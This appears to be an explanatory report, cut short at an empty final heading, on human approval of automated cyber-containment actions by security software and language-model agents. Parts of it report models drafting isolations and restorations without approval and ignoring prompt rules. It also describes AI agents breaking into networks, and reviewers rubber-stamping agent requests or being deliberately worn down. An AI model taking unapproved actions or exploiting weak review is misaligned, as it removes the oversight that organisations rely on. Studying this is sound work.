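# Human Approval Delay and Attacker Speed in Cyber Containment Decisions

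## Containment decisions and where human approval sits

In computer security, containment means cutting an intruder off, for example by isolating a device, disabling an account or blocking a connection. In larger organisations the job usually falls to a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches the organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. Software raises alerts, and the SOC triages them, deciding which show a real attack and how urgent each one is. If the attack looks real, a person or an automated system has to decide whether to cut off the machine or account involved. Many organisations want a person to approve that step first, because a mistake disrupts legitimate work. For example, a device usually can't do its job without a network connection. Cutting off a device, account or service that was not under attack is called wrongful containment.

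### One alert at three in the morning

Suppose a finance employee types their password into a fake login page one afternoon. At 3:00 the next morning, someone else uses that password to log in to the employee's workstation. Over the next few minutes, the intruder runs commands through PowerShell, a scripting tool built into Windows that administrators use every day, and searches the machine for other people's credentials. At 3:09, the intruder starts connecting to a finance database server that the employee has never used.

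That connection is the start of lateral movement, an intruder's move from the first compromised machine to others on the network. Intruders do this because the first machine is almost never the one they need, according to the security company CrowdStrike. Breakout time is the time from the first compromise to the start of lateral movement, which here is nine minutes. CrowdStrike's average for 2017 was just under two hours. Dwell time is the time from the first compromise to its discovery. If the SOC ignored the alerts and found the intruder two weeks later, dwell time would be two weeks and breakout time would still be nine minutes.

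The intruder's final goal is often to deploy ransomware, software that encrypts an organisation's files so that the attacker can demand payment for restoring them. Ransomware is a nuisance on one workstation, but it can stop the company from working if it reaches shared servers.

By now the detection software has raised several alerts, and someone has to connect them. *AgentSOC* (Roy and Singh, 2026) describes a prototype that does this with the help of a language model, using a worked example close to this one, except that it happens in the early afternoon. The prototype first finds that the account belongs to finance, the target is a database rated 9 out of 10 for importance, and the user has no history of opening it. The model then proposes explanations with confidence scores: 0.74 for misuse of a stolen login, 0.52 for abuse of login tickets to gain higher privileges, and 0.21 for an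 innocent misconfiguration. The prototype checks these against a map of the network and rejects the innocent explanation, because no service or scheduled task belonging to that user would account for the connection.

Next comes the recommendation. The prototype scores each possible action as 0.7 times its containment value minus 0.3 times its business impact:

| Action | Containment value | Business impact | Score |
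|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the workstation | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.599 |
| Disable the account | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.498 |
| Keep monitoring | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.105 |

Isolation comes out ahead, but that result depends heavily on the impact estimate of 0.15. If the workstation were in the middle of the payroll run, for example, and the true impact of isolating it were above about 0.49, disabling the account would be the better choice. Roy and Singh acknowledge that their impact scores are simplified estimates. They also ran the prototype in dry-run mode on a synthetic network of 50 nodes, so no workstation actually went offline. One of the better reasons to ask a person is that someone who knows about the payroll run could correct the estimate.

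The recommendation to isolate the device goes to the on-call analyst, whose phone rings at 3:10. *Isolate Endpoints from Network* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lists what a responder should establish before isolating a device: what type it is, what it does, who uses it and what that person's role is. The analyst wakes up, sees that the device is a laptop, makes these checks and approves the isolation at 3:25. Approval latency is the time between the analyst receiving the recommendation and deciding on it, which here is fifteen minutes. Real systems don't always record the timestamps needed to measure it.

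Isolating a device is itself quick. Microsoft's timeline of an incident at QNET, a direct-selling company, describes how its Defender software isolated a workstation without human approval. The software chose isolation 102 seconds after the first alerts, started the command 14 seconds later and completed it in another 12 seconds. An approval step would have come between the choice and the start of the command. This is a vendor's account of one incident that went well, but it shows how long each step took when nobody had to approve the isolation.

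The finance department's workstation drops off the network at about 3:26, and the intruder loses the connection to it. Whether that ends the attack depends on what the intruder did in the seventeen minutes after 3:09. If the intruder was still working through the workstation, they can no longer reach the database. If they had set up a separate way into the server, the SOC has isolated only one of the two machines it needed to.

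### What each action interrupts, and how to undo it

**Isolating a device** cuts its network traffic but keeps its link to the security software, so the SOC can keep watching the device and later release it. Microsoft's Defender documentation, *Take response actions on a device*, describes release as a button on the device's page. But devices that reach the internet through a web proxy might not recover from full isolation, and Microsoft supplies a script to force the release of Windows machines that stop responding. Isolating a server that runs virtual machines on Microsoft's Hyper-V also blocks the traffic of all those virtual machines. CISA points out that automated actions that need no live contact with the attacker may continue on an isolated device, which would include ransomware that is already encrypting the local disk.

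When a suspect device doesn't run the security software, Defender instructs the machines it manages to refuse all traffic to and from that device. Microsoft warns that the instruction can take up to five minutes to reach those machines.

**Disabling an account** acts on the stolen identity instead of the machine, so it blocks new sign-ins from anywhere. It is easy to reverse. According to the security firm Attic Security, the mailbox, group memberships and history survive, and re-enabling the account restores sign-in with no data recovery. However, many companies copy their accounts from an in-house directory to Microsoft's cloud, and if an administrator disables only the cloud copy, the next synchronisation may re-enable it.

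Disabling the account does not necessarily throw out an intruder who is already signed in, so responders also **end sessions**. After a login, Microsoft's identity service issues an access token, which opens applications and lasts one hour by default, and a refresh token, which obtains the next access token. Responders can revoke the refresh token, but CISA's *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens* (2025) notes that they can't revoke the access token, so an intruder may keep working until it expires. Microsoft offers a feature that ends access in near real time, but only in applications that support it, and some applications issue their own session tokens, which the identity service can't revoke. An intruder can therefore keep access after the account is disabled for longer than the fifteen minutes the analyst took to approve disabling it.

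Ending a session does not need to be reversed, because a legitimate user can sign in again. An attacker who still has the password can too, so the account has to stay disabled or get a new password in the meantime. Deleting credentials, by contrast, is permanent. MITRE's *Evict*, part of a US research organisation's catalogue of defensive techniques, lists it separately from account locking, which is temporary.

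Defender also has a milder option, which it applies only automatically. The account stays enabled, but protected devices block it from the kinds of remote access attackers use to spread, including remote desktop and file-sharing connections. Microsoft lifts this restriction automatically within five days, and an administrator can lift it sooner.

**Blocking an address** stops traffic to and from one network address. It is imprecise because devices change addresses and two devices can use the same one. Defender warns administrators when they try to cut off a device whose address another device also uses. It also warns them if the device is network equipment such as a router, since everything behind the router could lose its connection too. A block ends when someone deletes the rule or when the rule reaches its expiry time, if it has one.

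**Separating a network segment** means closing the routes between one part of the network, such as the finance department's machines, and the rest. This helps when the SOC knows roughly where the intruder is but not which machines are affected. It stops the intruder from moving out of the segment but not within it, and every healthy machine in the segment loses its outside connections too. Reopening the routes takes moments, but someone should check the machines first. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the incident guidance of the US standards agency NIST, includes a narrower version that moves only the compromised device to an isolated network set up for repairs.

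### Three places for the person

The analyst in the example approved the isolation before it happened. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) includes prior approval as one of several options on a scale of autonomy for security software, three of which are relevant here.

Under *approval of each action*, the software prepares the isolation and waits. The workstation stays connected until 3:25.

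Under *supervision*, the software isolates the workstation at 3:10, within limits set beforehand, while a person watches and can reverse the isolation. If the organisation requires that person to confirm or undo each action afterwards, this is provisional containment. The analyst still gets woken up and asks about the payroll run, but the workstation is isolated during those fifteen minutes, which cuts off the intruder or, if the alert was false, the employee.

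Under *later audit*, the software isolates the workstation and people learn of it later, perhaps from a log the next morning. Ghanem would allow this only where the action can be undone automatically and quickly, a mistake does little harm, an independent check exists, and an attacker has little ability to manipulate the inputs. His example is sorting and enriching alerts, which disconnects nobody. He would allow supervised isolation of a production machine if there is a tested way to restore it automatically. Otherwise, he would require approval for each action.

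People often use "human oversight" to mean either approval or supervision, and Ghanem thinks most disputes about oversight come down to which one is meant. Supervision can also be confused with later audit. A company with no night shift may believe it supervises containment actions overnight, but if nobody is awake to reverse them, it is only auditing them afterward.

Official guidance leaves organisations to decide how much containment to automate. Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations consider automating some containment actions, and recommend that staff be able to choose actions manually "instead of or in addition to" the automatic ones.

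### What language-model agents changed

Automatic containment is older than language models. SOCs have long used playbooks, which are fixed scripts that run when a particular alert fires, but these scripts couldn't interpret unfamiliar evidence.

An agent built on a language model tries to investigate alerts by working in a loop. It looks at the current evidence, chooses a tool such as a log search, runs it, reads the result and decides what to do next. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) tests two of the skills involved, pulling the right data out of the logs and telling real alerts from false ones. *ProvAgent* (2026) argues that models should have real authority to investigate instead of only advising. Authority to investigate is much narrower than authority to disconnect systems. Roy and Singh's design also lets the system act, sending plans with a high projected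 impact to an analyst and allowing lower-risk ones to proceed to execution.

When analysts had to gather the evidence themselves, approval added very little delay, because someone who had spent half an hour understanding an alert had more or less made the decision already. Roy and Singh report that their prototype gets from alert to ranked actions in about half a second, so if a person must then approve the action, nearly all of the remaining delay comes from that step. The approver is also less well placed to judge than before, having read a summary instead of investigating the alert. For roughly this reason, Ghanem wants approvers to form their own judgement before they see the machine's recommendation, but doing that properly takes time, and there is pressure to make approval faster.

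SOC practitioners are wary of handing judgement over to language models. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 of them from 17 organisations for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. Most valued the models for repetitive work such as writing reports, but a majority rejected them for core decisions such as detection and incident analysis. Some of the interviews date from January 2025, so part of this scepticism is about models that are now well out of date. But the practitioners blamed the models less than their own SOCs' lack of readiness and people's tendency to over-rely on the output, and a better model would not fix those problems. They also said they were still strongly inclined to adopt the tools, and that competitors left them few alternatives.

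*LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 100 peer-reviewed papers and concluded that the field has built agents that can act, but not yet agents whose authority is limited or whose behaviour can be audited.

People who want to remove the approval step say that intruders now spread faster than a person can respond, so containment has to take effect without waiting for approval. Their opponents say that software cuts off the wrong systems too often, and with too much harm, to act without a person's consent. These opponents disagree among themselves about whether that person must judge each case or can approve whole types of action in advance.

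## The case for containing without approval

People who want to remove the approval step usually argue from speed, but speed is only half of what they need. In full, the argument runs like this:

1. Intruders spread from the first machine to others within minutes, and sometimes within seconds.
2. Getting a person's approval takes longer than that.
3. Containing intruders before they spread avoids most of the loss they would cause.
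4. Software chooses what to contain accurately enough that its mistakes cost less than the losses it prevents.

Therefore, containment should take effect without waiting for a person to approve it.

The conclusion follows only if all four hold. If intruders needed a day to spread, the fifteen minutes the analyst took in the 3:00 a.m. example would do almost no harm. Waiting for approval would also do little harm if analysts could approve an isolation within a few seconds. If the intruder does most of the damage on the first machine, say by copying a customer list stored there, stopping the spread prevents little of it. And software that keeps isolating healthy servers could cost a company more than the intruders would.

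In the 3:00 a.m. example, the intruder reached a second machine a minute before the analyst's phone rang. Removing approval would still have helped, because the workstation would have gone offline about fifteen minutes sooner. The argument is therefore stronger if it rests only on the loss growing while the intruder stays connected, and not on beating the intruder to the second machine.

The conclusion rules out only approval beforehand. Provisional containment, in which a person reviews the action afterward, already satisfies it. Dropping that review as well requires a further argument.

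### Who makes the argument, and how far they go

George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, made an extreme version of the speed claim in his keynote at the company's Fal.Con conference on 1 September 2026. For years he had announced ever shorter breakout times, and he had called the fastest, 27 seconds, machine speed. According to CRN's *George Kurtz's 5 Boldest AI Statements At CrowdStrike Fal.Con 2026* (2026), he now said that 27 seconds was only "human speed with better tools" and that there is "actually no time at all" to deal with attacks by AI agents. *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) quotes the company's president, Michael Sentonas, as saying at the same conference that "there's no gap left to measure."

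If defenders literally had no time, even software would be too slow. Kurtz concluded that defenders need AI as capable as the attackers', which CrowdStrike began offering that day in a product called SafeMind. Defenders could use such AI and still keep some approvals. Underhill (2026), in *CrowdStrike FalCon 2026*, reports that Austin Murphy, a CrowdStrike vice-president, described people as both taking part in decisions and overseeing software that acts by itself. In SiliconANGLE's coverage of the keynote, an analyst called it a wake-up call, though such attacks aren't yet happening at scale.

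The security company Darktrace has made the argument for much longer. In *Darktrace Discoveries 2018*, Darktrace (2018) wrote that security teams "simply cannot keep pace" and that automatic response stops threats "more effectively than any human can". The company has also done more than most advocates to defend the claim about accuracy. According to a Darktrace (2018) white paper, its response software, Antigena, learns how each device normally behaves and tries to block only what is abnormal. It might start by blocking one suspicious connection. If the behaviour continues, it limits the device to what similar devices usually do, and then to what that device usually does. In theory, this lets an employee keep working on a suspect laptop.

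Antigena also had a "Human Confirmation Mode", in which the security team approved each action. Darktrace presented this as a temporary step that let customers build confidence before switching to the fully automatic mode. Its recent language is more careful. In a Darktrace blog post of 30 November 2026, Kellie Regan wrote that people should stay in charge, but that the response can't wait for someone to do every step by hand.

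Curt Aubley is more outspoken. He is the chief executive and co-founder of Sevii, which sells software to investigate, contain and clean up attacks automatically. In *The Defender's Dilemma*, Aubley (2026) argued that AI brings limited benefit if it automates tasks without reducing human involvement. *Autonomous AI Defense* (2026) followed four days later, subtitled "It's Time to Take AI Off the Leash". But he would keep some approvals. In his SC Media column, *How autonomous defense and remediation stands up to AI cyber threats*, he calls for responding "without a human in the loop", yet has security teams review and approve the isolation of high-value systems. He would fully automate only the protection of low-risk systems.

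A CyberScoop opinion piece argues that responding in seconds "requires removing humans from the tactical security loop". BizTechReports' *Machine-Speed Cyber Warfare Forces Shift Beyond Human-in-the-Loop Security Models* (2026) reports a similar view from the vendor Holocron Security, that sorting alerts faster won't close the gap with attackers as long as a person still has to approve the action.

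Kurtz and Aubley both cite the incident in which OpenAI's models, acting as autonomous agents, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Sevii Targets AI-Speed Attacks With Preemptive Autonomous Defense*, Aubley told SecurityWeek that it was "mathematically impossible for a human to keep up". But by Kurtz's account, the security tools detected the activity and didn't raise enough alarms for anyone to page the administrators. The delay was therefore in triage, before anyone had asked for approval to contain the attack. Automatic containment would have helped only if the software had identified the attack when the alarms did not.

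### What changed at CrowdStrike

Five years earlier, CrowdStrike defended its use of human analysts in *Vendor Hype Gives New Meaning to the Term “Zero Trust Security”* (2021), under the heading "There Is No Auto-pilot in Cybersecurity". Competitors had called its 1-10-60 rule outdated and implied that its products were slow and needed people to operate them. The rule challenges a security team to detect an intruder within one minute, have an analyst assess the activity within ten, and isolate or remove the threat within sixty.

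The post was less opposed to automation than its heading suggests. CrowdStrike insisted that its software already blocked malware, which runs at machine speed, without human involvement. It wanted people for attacks in which an intruder works by hand, at human speed. These intruders often use stolen passwords and legitimate tools, and leave no malicious program to block. CrowdStrike's analysts had identified more than 65,000 potential intrusions of this kind in a year.

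AI agents have undermined that division of labour, because they do the hands-on work at closer to the speed of malware. Adam Meyers, who leads attacker tracking at CrowdStrike, told Columbus that a human intruder issues dozens of commands an hour and an AI agent about 1,500. In one campaign against Argentine healthcare organisations, an agent found its first route blocked and tried another 29 seconds later. Seventeen minutes after that, it had extracted five scrambled passwords from the server that controls network logins. Meyers stressed that the agents were using known techniques, only faster.

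The breakout figures have also changed. In 2021, CrowdStrike put the average for financially motivated attackers at about an hour and a half, which left room for a sixty-minute rule. Its latest average is 29 minutes, and Meyers now says that "1-10-60 is kind of dead". But only the sixty-minute limit is out of date. An analyst who finished assessing the intrusion within ten minutes could still approve an isolation well before a 29-minute breakout, provided the isolation itself then took seconds. Much faster attacks leave no time for the analyst, so the case for containing without approval depends a good deal on how common those attacks are.

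CrowdStrike's commercial position also changed between 2021, when it was answering rivals who portrayed its reliance on analysts as a weakness, and 2026, when it was launching AI agents. That may have affected the emphasis, but the company changed its view of which attacks are too fast for people while keeping nearly the same underlying principle.

### Friday evening at a telecoms company

The claim that approval takes too long is most convincing when nobody is available to give it. Justin Fier of Darktrace gives an example in *How Autonomous Response AI is Winning Automated Extortion* (2019). At 7:05 pm on a Friday, just after the security team at a large telecommunications company had left for the weekend, an employee opened his personal email on a work smartphone and accidentally downloaded ransomware. Within seconds the phone was connecting to a server on Tor, a network that conceals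 who is communicating with whom.

The ransomware began encrypting files on the company's shared drives. Darktrace's software raised an urgent alert nine seconds later, and after a few more seconds it began blocking every attempt to write encrypted files to those drives. If the software had needed approval, and nobody had looked until 9:00 on Monday morning, the request would have waited almost 62 hours.

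Fier published this account on 19 June 2019, but neither he nor Darktrace's *Autonomous Response* (2019), which retells it, dates the attack. It closely resembles a case at a large financial company described in Darktrace (2017). There, too, an employee opened personal email on a work device, the alert came nine seconds after encryption started, and the security team had supposedly gone home for the weekend. But the logs in the 2017 account are from Thursday 17 November, which must be 2016, so the weekend hadn't begun. The two accounts may describe different attacks, or one attack with the customer's details changed. At best, the Friday case is a vendor's undated account of an attack more than seven years old.

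The 2017 account shows why approval can be too slow against ransomware that has started encrypting. The software stopped the encryption after 33 seconds, and even an analyst who answered the call and approved within fifteen minutes would have been far too late. But this was malware, which CrowdStrike was willing to block automatically even while defending its use of analysts. The action was also very narrow, since the software blocked only some file writes and the employee kept the phone. Someone could accept automatic containment here and still want a person to approve disconnecting a server.

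Nights and weekends matter for slower attacks too. Heinemeyer (2026), in *Why Most Ransomware Attacks Occur "After Hours"*, says that encryption begins after hours or at the weekend in 76% of ransomware infections, and that attackers choose these times deliberately. They may well do so, but the figure isn't evidence of it, because a forty-hour working week leaves 128 of the week's 168 hours, also 76%, outside working time. Attackers who picked their moment at random would produce the same figure. The advocates' argument doesn't depend on deliberate timing, because if a company has security staff only during office hours, most encryption will start when they are away.

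Those companies lack a person on duty, and there are other ways to solve that problem. In 2018 Darktrace itself was selling a phone app that let staff approve containment with one tap when they were out of the office. That would be quick enough in many attacks. Heinemeyer describes an intruder who got into a network more than a week before encrypting it on Christmas Day. The software raised alerts at every stage, but an overstretched security team didn't act on them. In another Darktrace case, the ransomware was downloaded four hours before the first file was encrypted, and again nobody was watching the alerts. Automatic containment could have stopped both attacks, but so could a person who read the alerts and had the authority to act.

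### Cheap mistakes and expensive attacks

Advocates reasonably reply to worries about mistakes that a mistaken lockout is easy to undo, unlike the encryption of a server. Aubley told SecurityWeek that when a laptop appears compromised, Sevii's software first checks that the detection is real, then isolates the laptop, disables the user's account, ends its sessions and forces a new password. It then removes the malicious programs, reconnects the laptop and watches it for further trouble. The whole process typically takes two to fifteen minutes, so an employee locked out by a false alert loses little time but has to set a new password.

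A successful attack can cost far more. TechRadar's *The ascent of autonomous attacks and the race to contain them* cites the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, which made a loss of £485 million after an attack in 2025.

This difference greatly reduces how accurate the software has to be to satisfy the fourth premise. Suppose that waiting for approval would let a real intruder do an extra £1 million of damage, and that wrongly isolating a laptop costs £1,000. Isolating laptops immediately would be worthwhile even if only one alert in 500 were real, because 500 isolations would prevent £1 million of damage and cause about £500,000 of disruption.

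But only the extra damage done during the wait counts against requiring approval. Jaguar Land Rover's £485 million figure is the company's overall loss, so it doesn't measure the cost of the attack, let alone the cost of a delay in containing it. The harm from mistaken containment also varies a great deal. Reconnecting a payment server may take one click, but that doesn't bring back the customers who couldn't pay while it was offline. The argument for containing without approval is strongest for ordinary laptops, which is roughly where Aubley himself would apply it.

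### Advocates with something to sell

Nearly everyone quoted here sells automated security, and the companies are not entirely independent of each other. Sevii says it was selected for a 2026 startup accelerator run by CrowdStrike, Amazon's cloud business and the chipmaker Nvidia. This doesn't make the argument wrong, and companies that respond to thousands of attacks are well placed to measure how fast intruders spread. But their commercial interest is a reason to check their figures, particularly those on accuracy, because vendors have far more incentive to publish their successes than their mistakes.

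Darktrace's 2019 report lists among its successes a case at an investment firm in South Africa, where a laptop began scanning hundreds of addresses on the internal network. Antigena restricted the laptop for an hour. A few hours later it began running commands on other computers, and Antigena blocked its outgoing file-transfer connections. The laptop belonged to a member of the IT team who had been using an unauthorised tool to look for weaknesses in the network. Darktrace presents this as stopping a malicious insider, but the employee may have been doing something useful without permission, in which case a sceptic might count it as a wrongful containment.

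Even a low error rate can also produce frequent mistakes when a system acts often. In 2018, Darktrace announced that Antigena was protecting more than 200 organisations and blocking seven threats a minute. If seven was the combined total, each organisation averaged up to fifty automatic actions a day. A 2% error rate would then mean about one mistake a day at each organisation. Whether this is tolerable depends on whether the mistake blocks a single unusual connection or takes down a server.

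Practitioners seem to want to give AI more autonomy than they have so far. *AI-assisted detection is easy to trust. AI-led containment isn’t* (2026), an article in Cybersecurity Dive sponsored by the workflow automation vendor Tines, reports Tines's survey of 70 security leaders and practitioners. While 91% planned to give AI more autonomy in 2027, only 26% were using it for containment, compared with 64% for detecting threats. The sample is small, the sponsor benefits from the trend, and using AI for containment needn't mean letting it act without approval. Although it sells automation, Tines says the gap exists because many teams have never agreed how much disruption they would accept from a containment action, and being confident that an attack is real doesn't settle that.

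## The case for keeping a person's approval

People who want to keep the approval step can argue that an analyst may know things that no log contains, which is a stronger argument than claiming that analysts reason better than software. The analyst may have heard that the database team is moving customer records to a new server tonight, or that the engineer who is logging in to thirty machines in ten minutes is fixing an outage. Detection software could flag the first as data theft and the second as lateral movement. In a simulation in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), automatic containment cut off an engineer in roughly the second situation.

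According to *Organizational Context for the Enterprise Security Brain* (2026), this kind of knowledge matters if two identically configured systems would call for different judgements. Analysing the machines more closely can't tell them apart, because everything observable about them is the same.

One SOC manager whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed had a language model that kept flagging the company's nightly backups. Large encrypted transfers at night look like theft, and the model had no information about the backup schedule. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem at a university SOC, where analysts tried an AI assistant on real alerts. The assistant marked 40 alerts as uncertain, and the analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 came from a single detection rule, for a service that makes a private machine reachable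 from the internet. An intruder might use that service to get back in, but the analysts knew that students at the university routinely set it up.

Local knowledge helps a person judge whether an alert is a real attack and what a containment action would break. A login from an unusual place may be an intruder or an employee on a trip, and disconnecting the wrong server can stop the whole business even when the attack is real. Huntress, which sells monitoring by human analysts, makes both points in *Incident Response Automation*.

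The argument has two weaknesses. First, organisations can write down much of this knowledge, and a model that has the backup schedule should stop flagging the backups. About half of the practitioners in the interview study blamed the models' errors on missing context of this sort. Second, better searching can reduce errors. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes an agent that cut missed attacks on a benchmark from 40.4% to 3.1%, partly by requiring stronger evidence before closing an alert, though the paper still recommends human review of high-impact decisions. The argument will probably become weaker for facts that rarely change, such as who owns a server, and hold up better for arrangements made the same day.

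The other weakness is that the approver has to know about events such as a server migration. Ten of the 25 interviewees worked for managed SOCs, which watch other companies' networks, and an analyst there may not know that a migration is happening. Reaching the server's owner instead would take longer.

### A locked account and a critical server

Thurner and colleagues interviewed seven analysts, nine security engineers, six managers or security chiefs, and three red teamers, who attack their own organisation's systems to find weaknesses. The interviews continued until April 2026 and lasted 79 minutes on average. Each participant worked alone on an online whiteboard. They listed possible uses of language models, ranked them by impact and feasibility, drew an ideal workflow and then argued against it. Finally, they rated five risks the researchers had chosen, including over-reliance.

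Two analysts disagreed about automated response. One, who worked at a managed SOC, thought automated actions were too risky. The other, who worked in-house and had more than twenty years' experience, thought acting late was riskier than acting on a model's mistake. "If an account is accidentally locked, it's not a big deal," this analyst said, because an administrator can unlock it the next day.

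These positions are closer than they sound, because the two participants were talking about different things. The in-house analyst was talking about an account, while the manager with the backup problem gave blocking a legitimate partner's domain and isolating a critical server as examples of harmful mistakes. The study doesn't report how many participants took each side, and its volunteers had all used language models already, so it can't show which view is more common among practitioners.

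Most participants wanted a person to check a model's output before it took effect. A majority also wanted the models to err on the side of false alarms, since a person would make the final check. That setting is sensible with human review, but if the organisation later drops the review and keeps the setting, the software will cut off more healthy machines. An error rate that analysts found tolerable when a person checked the output may be far too high for automatic containment.

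Some participants also cared about accountability. One security chief pointed out that a customer whose files have been encrypted will want to know who was responsible. Requiring a person's approval identifies someone as responsible, but participants observed that analysts feel less accountable once they share a decision with an AI system.

### What the models proposed in 200 incidents

*SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Vaz de Meneses et al., 2026) measured how often a model would recommend something that needs approval, which interviews can't show. The study used 200 real, closed incidents from a financial-sector SOC. They came from ten categories and weren't meant to be a representative sample. About three-quarters were malware or general "suspicious activity".

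Two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, planned a response to every incident twice, once with the SOC's rules in the prompt and once without, producing 800 plans. The models could choose from five actions: collecting forensic evidence, isolating a machine, resetting administrator passwords, blocking an outside address, and restoring a machine to service. Isolating or restoring a machine required approval. For comparison, the researchers translated the tasks analysts had recorded in each case into the same five actions.

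A separate program, the verifier, then checked the plans. It applied fixed rules and contained no language model, so it always treated the same plan the same way. If a plan included isolation or restoration and the case file held no evidence of approval, the verifier deleted that action.

Without the rules in the prompt, 36% of Claude's plans and 54% of GPT's contained at least one unapproved action. Adding the rules lowered GPT's rate to 47% and raised Claude's to 87%. The verifier deleted 466 actions in total, and no plan lost a step it shared with the analysts' baseline.

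Claude's result matters most to anyone designing an approval step. Both models are now old, and a newer one may follow such rules better, but putting a rule in a prompt does not enforce it. If an organisation wants approval before isolation, a control outside the model must block isolation until a person approves it.

The 466 deletions are much weaker evidence of harm. Of these, 431 were restorations, which are part of recovery, not containment, and only 35 were isolations. The models were only drafting plans for an analyst to review, so an unapproved action in a draft isn't a malfunction. Barbieri and colleagues also tested a version in which the verifier passes the 466 actions to an analyst instead of deleting them.

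The finding that no plan lost a shared step is also weaker than it looks. None of the analysts' baselines included a restoration, so deleting restorations couldn't remove anything shared. The same seems to be true of isolations. The models proposed 35 isolations that the analysts hadn't carried out, and the verifier deleted 35, apparently because it counted an isolation as approved if it appeared in the analysts' records. The researchers had no approval logs, so they inferred approval from the recorded tasks, which is also why the analysts' own plans show no violations.

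No machine went offline in this study, and nobody judged whether the models' 35 extra isolations would have been mistakes. The models differed from the analysts on isolation in only 78 of the 800 plans, with those 35 extra isolations and 43 missing ones. That is weak evidence for removing approval, because the analysts' records contain 191 isolations across the 200 incidents, and a program that always recommended isolation would have agreed with them about as often. Testing the argument from context would require many cases in which the machine should have stayed connected, and this collection has very few.

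### Do approvers catch mistakes?

The main objection to approval is that busy people approve whatever they see, so it delays containment without providing a check. The SOC manager quoted above expected reviewers to skip one check, find that nothing went wrong, and skip the next. A few other participants admitted that they didn't always verify a model's output.

The starkest figures come from programming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. A blog post by the vendor Hyrax relays a more direct test, in which human reviewers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (just under 14%) and an automatic classifier caught 89%. The reviewers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or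 more requests. Anthropic had a reason to stress the failings of manual review because it was making automatic approval the default, but the gap between the reviewers and the classifier is very large.

There is less evidence from security work. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a review of AI agents for running computer networks, found no study devoted to how well operators keep up their scrutiny over long use. The closest thing to a test of approval is a randomised trial by a Microsoft employee, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025). In it, 167 outside analysts sorted emails that Microsoft staff had reported as suspicious. Some saw the verdict and reasoning of Microsoft's AI agent, and a control group saw neither. Bono planted false verdicts, each with a plausible explanation.

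When the agent wrongly called a malicious email harmless, 46% of the analysts who saw the verdict missed the attack, compared with 17% of the control group. The opposite error, calling a harmless email malicious, would lead to wrongful containment. When the agent made that error, 54% of analysts agreed with it, but 48% of the control group made the same mistake unaided, and the difference could easily be chance. Bono concludes that analysts don't rubber-stamp malicious verdicts. That seems fair, but they still accepted more than half of the false alarms and rejected 12% of the correct malicious verdicts.

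Suppose software recommends 100 containment actions, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong, the accuracy Bono told the analysts to expect. Approvers who performed as those analysts did would stop about nine of the wrong actions and ten of the right ones. Even ignoring the harm from delay, this is worthwhile only if a wrongful containment does more harm than a missed attack.

However, these analysts were outsiders who spent about fifty seconds on each email and had no more information than the agent. If approval is valuable because approvers have local knowledge, approvers like these should add the least.

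The analysts in the university SOC did know their network, and they were much less compliant. They worked 108 tickets with the assistant, which could look things up but not act, and used at least part of its draft report in 91% of them. But they removed its recommended action in 34 tickets, almost half of the 70 that it hadn't classified as harmless. In two of those 34, the action had already been taken.

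Banstola and colleagues didn't check independently whether the analysts were right. Three people handled 100 of the tickets, managers had selected the participants for their experience, and not every recommended action was necessarily containment. The assistant and the analysts directly contradicted each other on seven tickets. The researchers found a clear error by the assistant in only one and regard the other six as judgement calls. So the high rejection rate shows that these analysts were reading the recommendations, but not that their decisions were better.

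### Asking less often, with more to go on

A supporter of approval can accept most of this and reply that the problems come from how organisations ask for approval and are not inherent in asking a person. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with how coding agents handled files. In 80 of them, users had turned off approval requests, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds in a session. In 31, the request displayed a command without showing what it would do to the user's files.

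The obvious remedy for the first problem is to ask for approval less often. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft has argued for sending people only the higher-impact or uncertain actions. Huntress concedes that an analyst who makes the same containment decision fifty times a day will eventually miss a detail, and would leave clear cases to automatic playbooks. Asking less often could also help security, since researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to try to wear reviewers down on purpose. The coding figures offer some support, since users who approved 97% of individual requests rejected 39% of the agent's overall plans. Hyrax infers that they read plans carefully, although people also reject plans because they wanted something different.

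Approvers also need better evidence, which more explanation from the model may not provide. One of Thurner and colleagues' interviewees warned that a model's explanation can be persuasive even when its answer is wrong. At the university, analysts used the assistant on only three tickets in its first four weeks, although its information was correct. They wanted screenshots from the original security tools, which a text-only model couldn't have made up. Their use of the assistant rose sharply once it attached these screenshots. A request to isolate a server could likewise include the original log entries, the server's owner and the services that would stop.

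An organisation can also test whether its approvers catch bad proposals. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends planting proposals that are materially wrong, blocking them from taking effect, and counting how many the reviewers catch. Approval latency and rejection rates are easier to collect but harder to interpret, because a quick approval may come from an expert or from someone who didn't check the proposal. If approvers pass nearly every planted mistake, the organisation in effect has automatic containment with a delay, which may be common. In Darktrace's *Cybersecurity Operations*, a vendor survey, around 60% of respondents in several roles said that AI in their SOC could act with human approval, and only about 9% said it could act independently.

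If software asks for approval less often, it will contain some devices and accounts on its own, and somebody has to decide in advance which ones.

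## The case for approving types of action in advance

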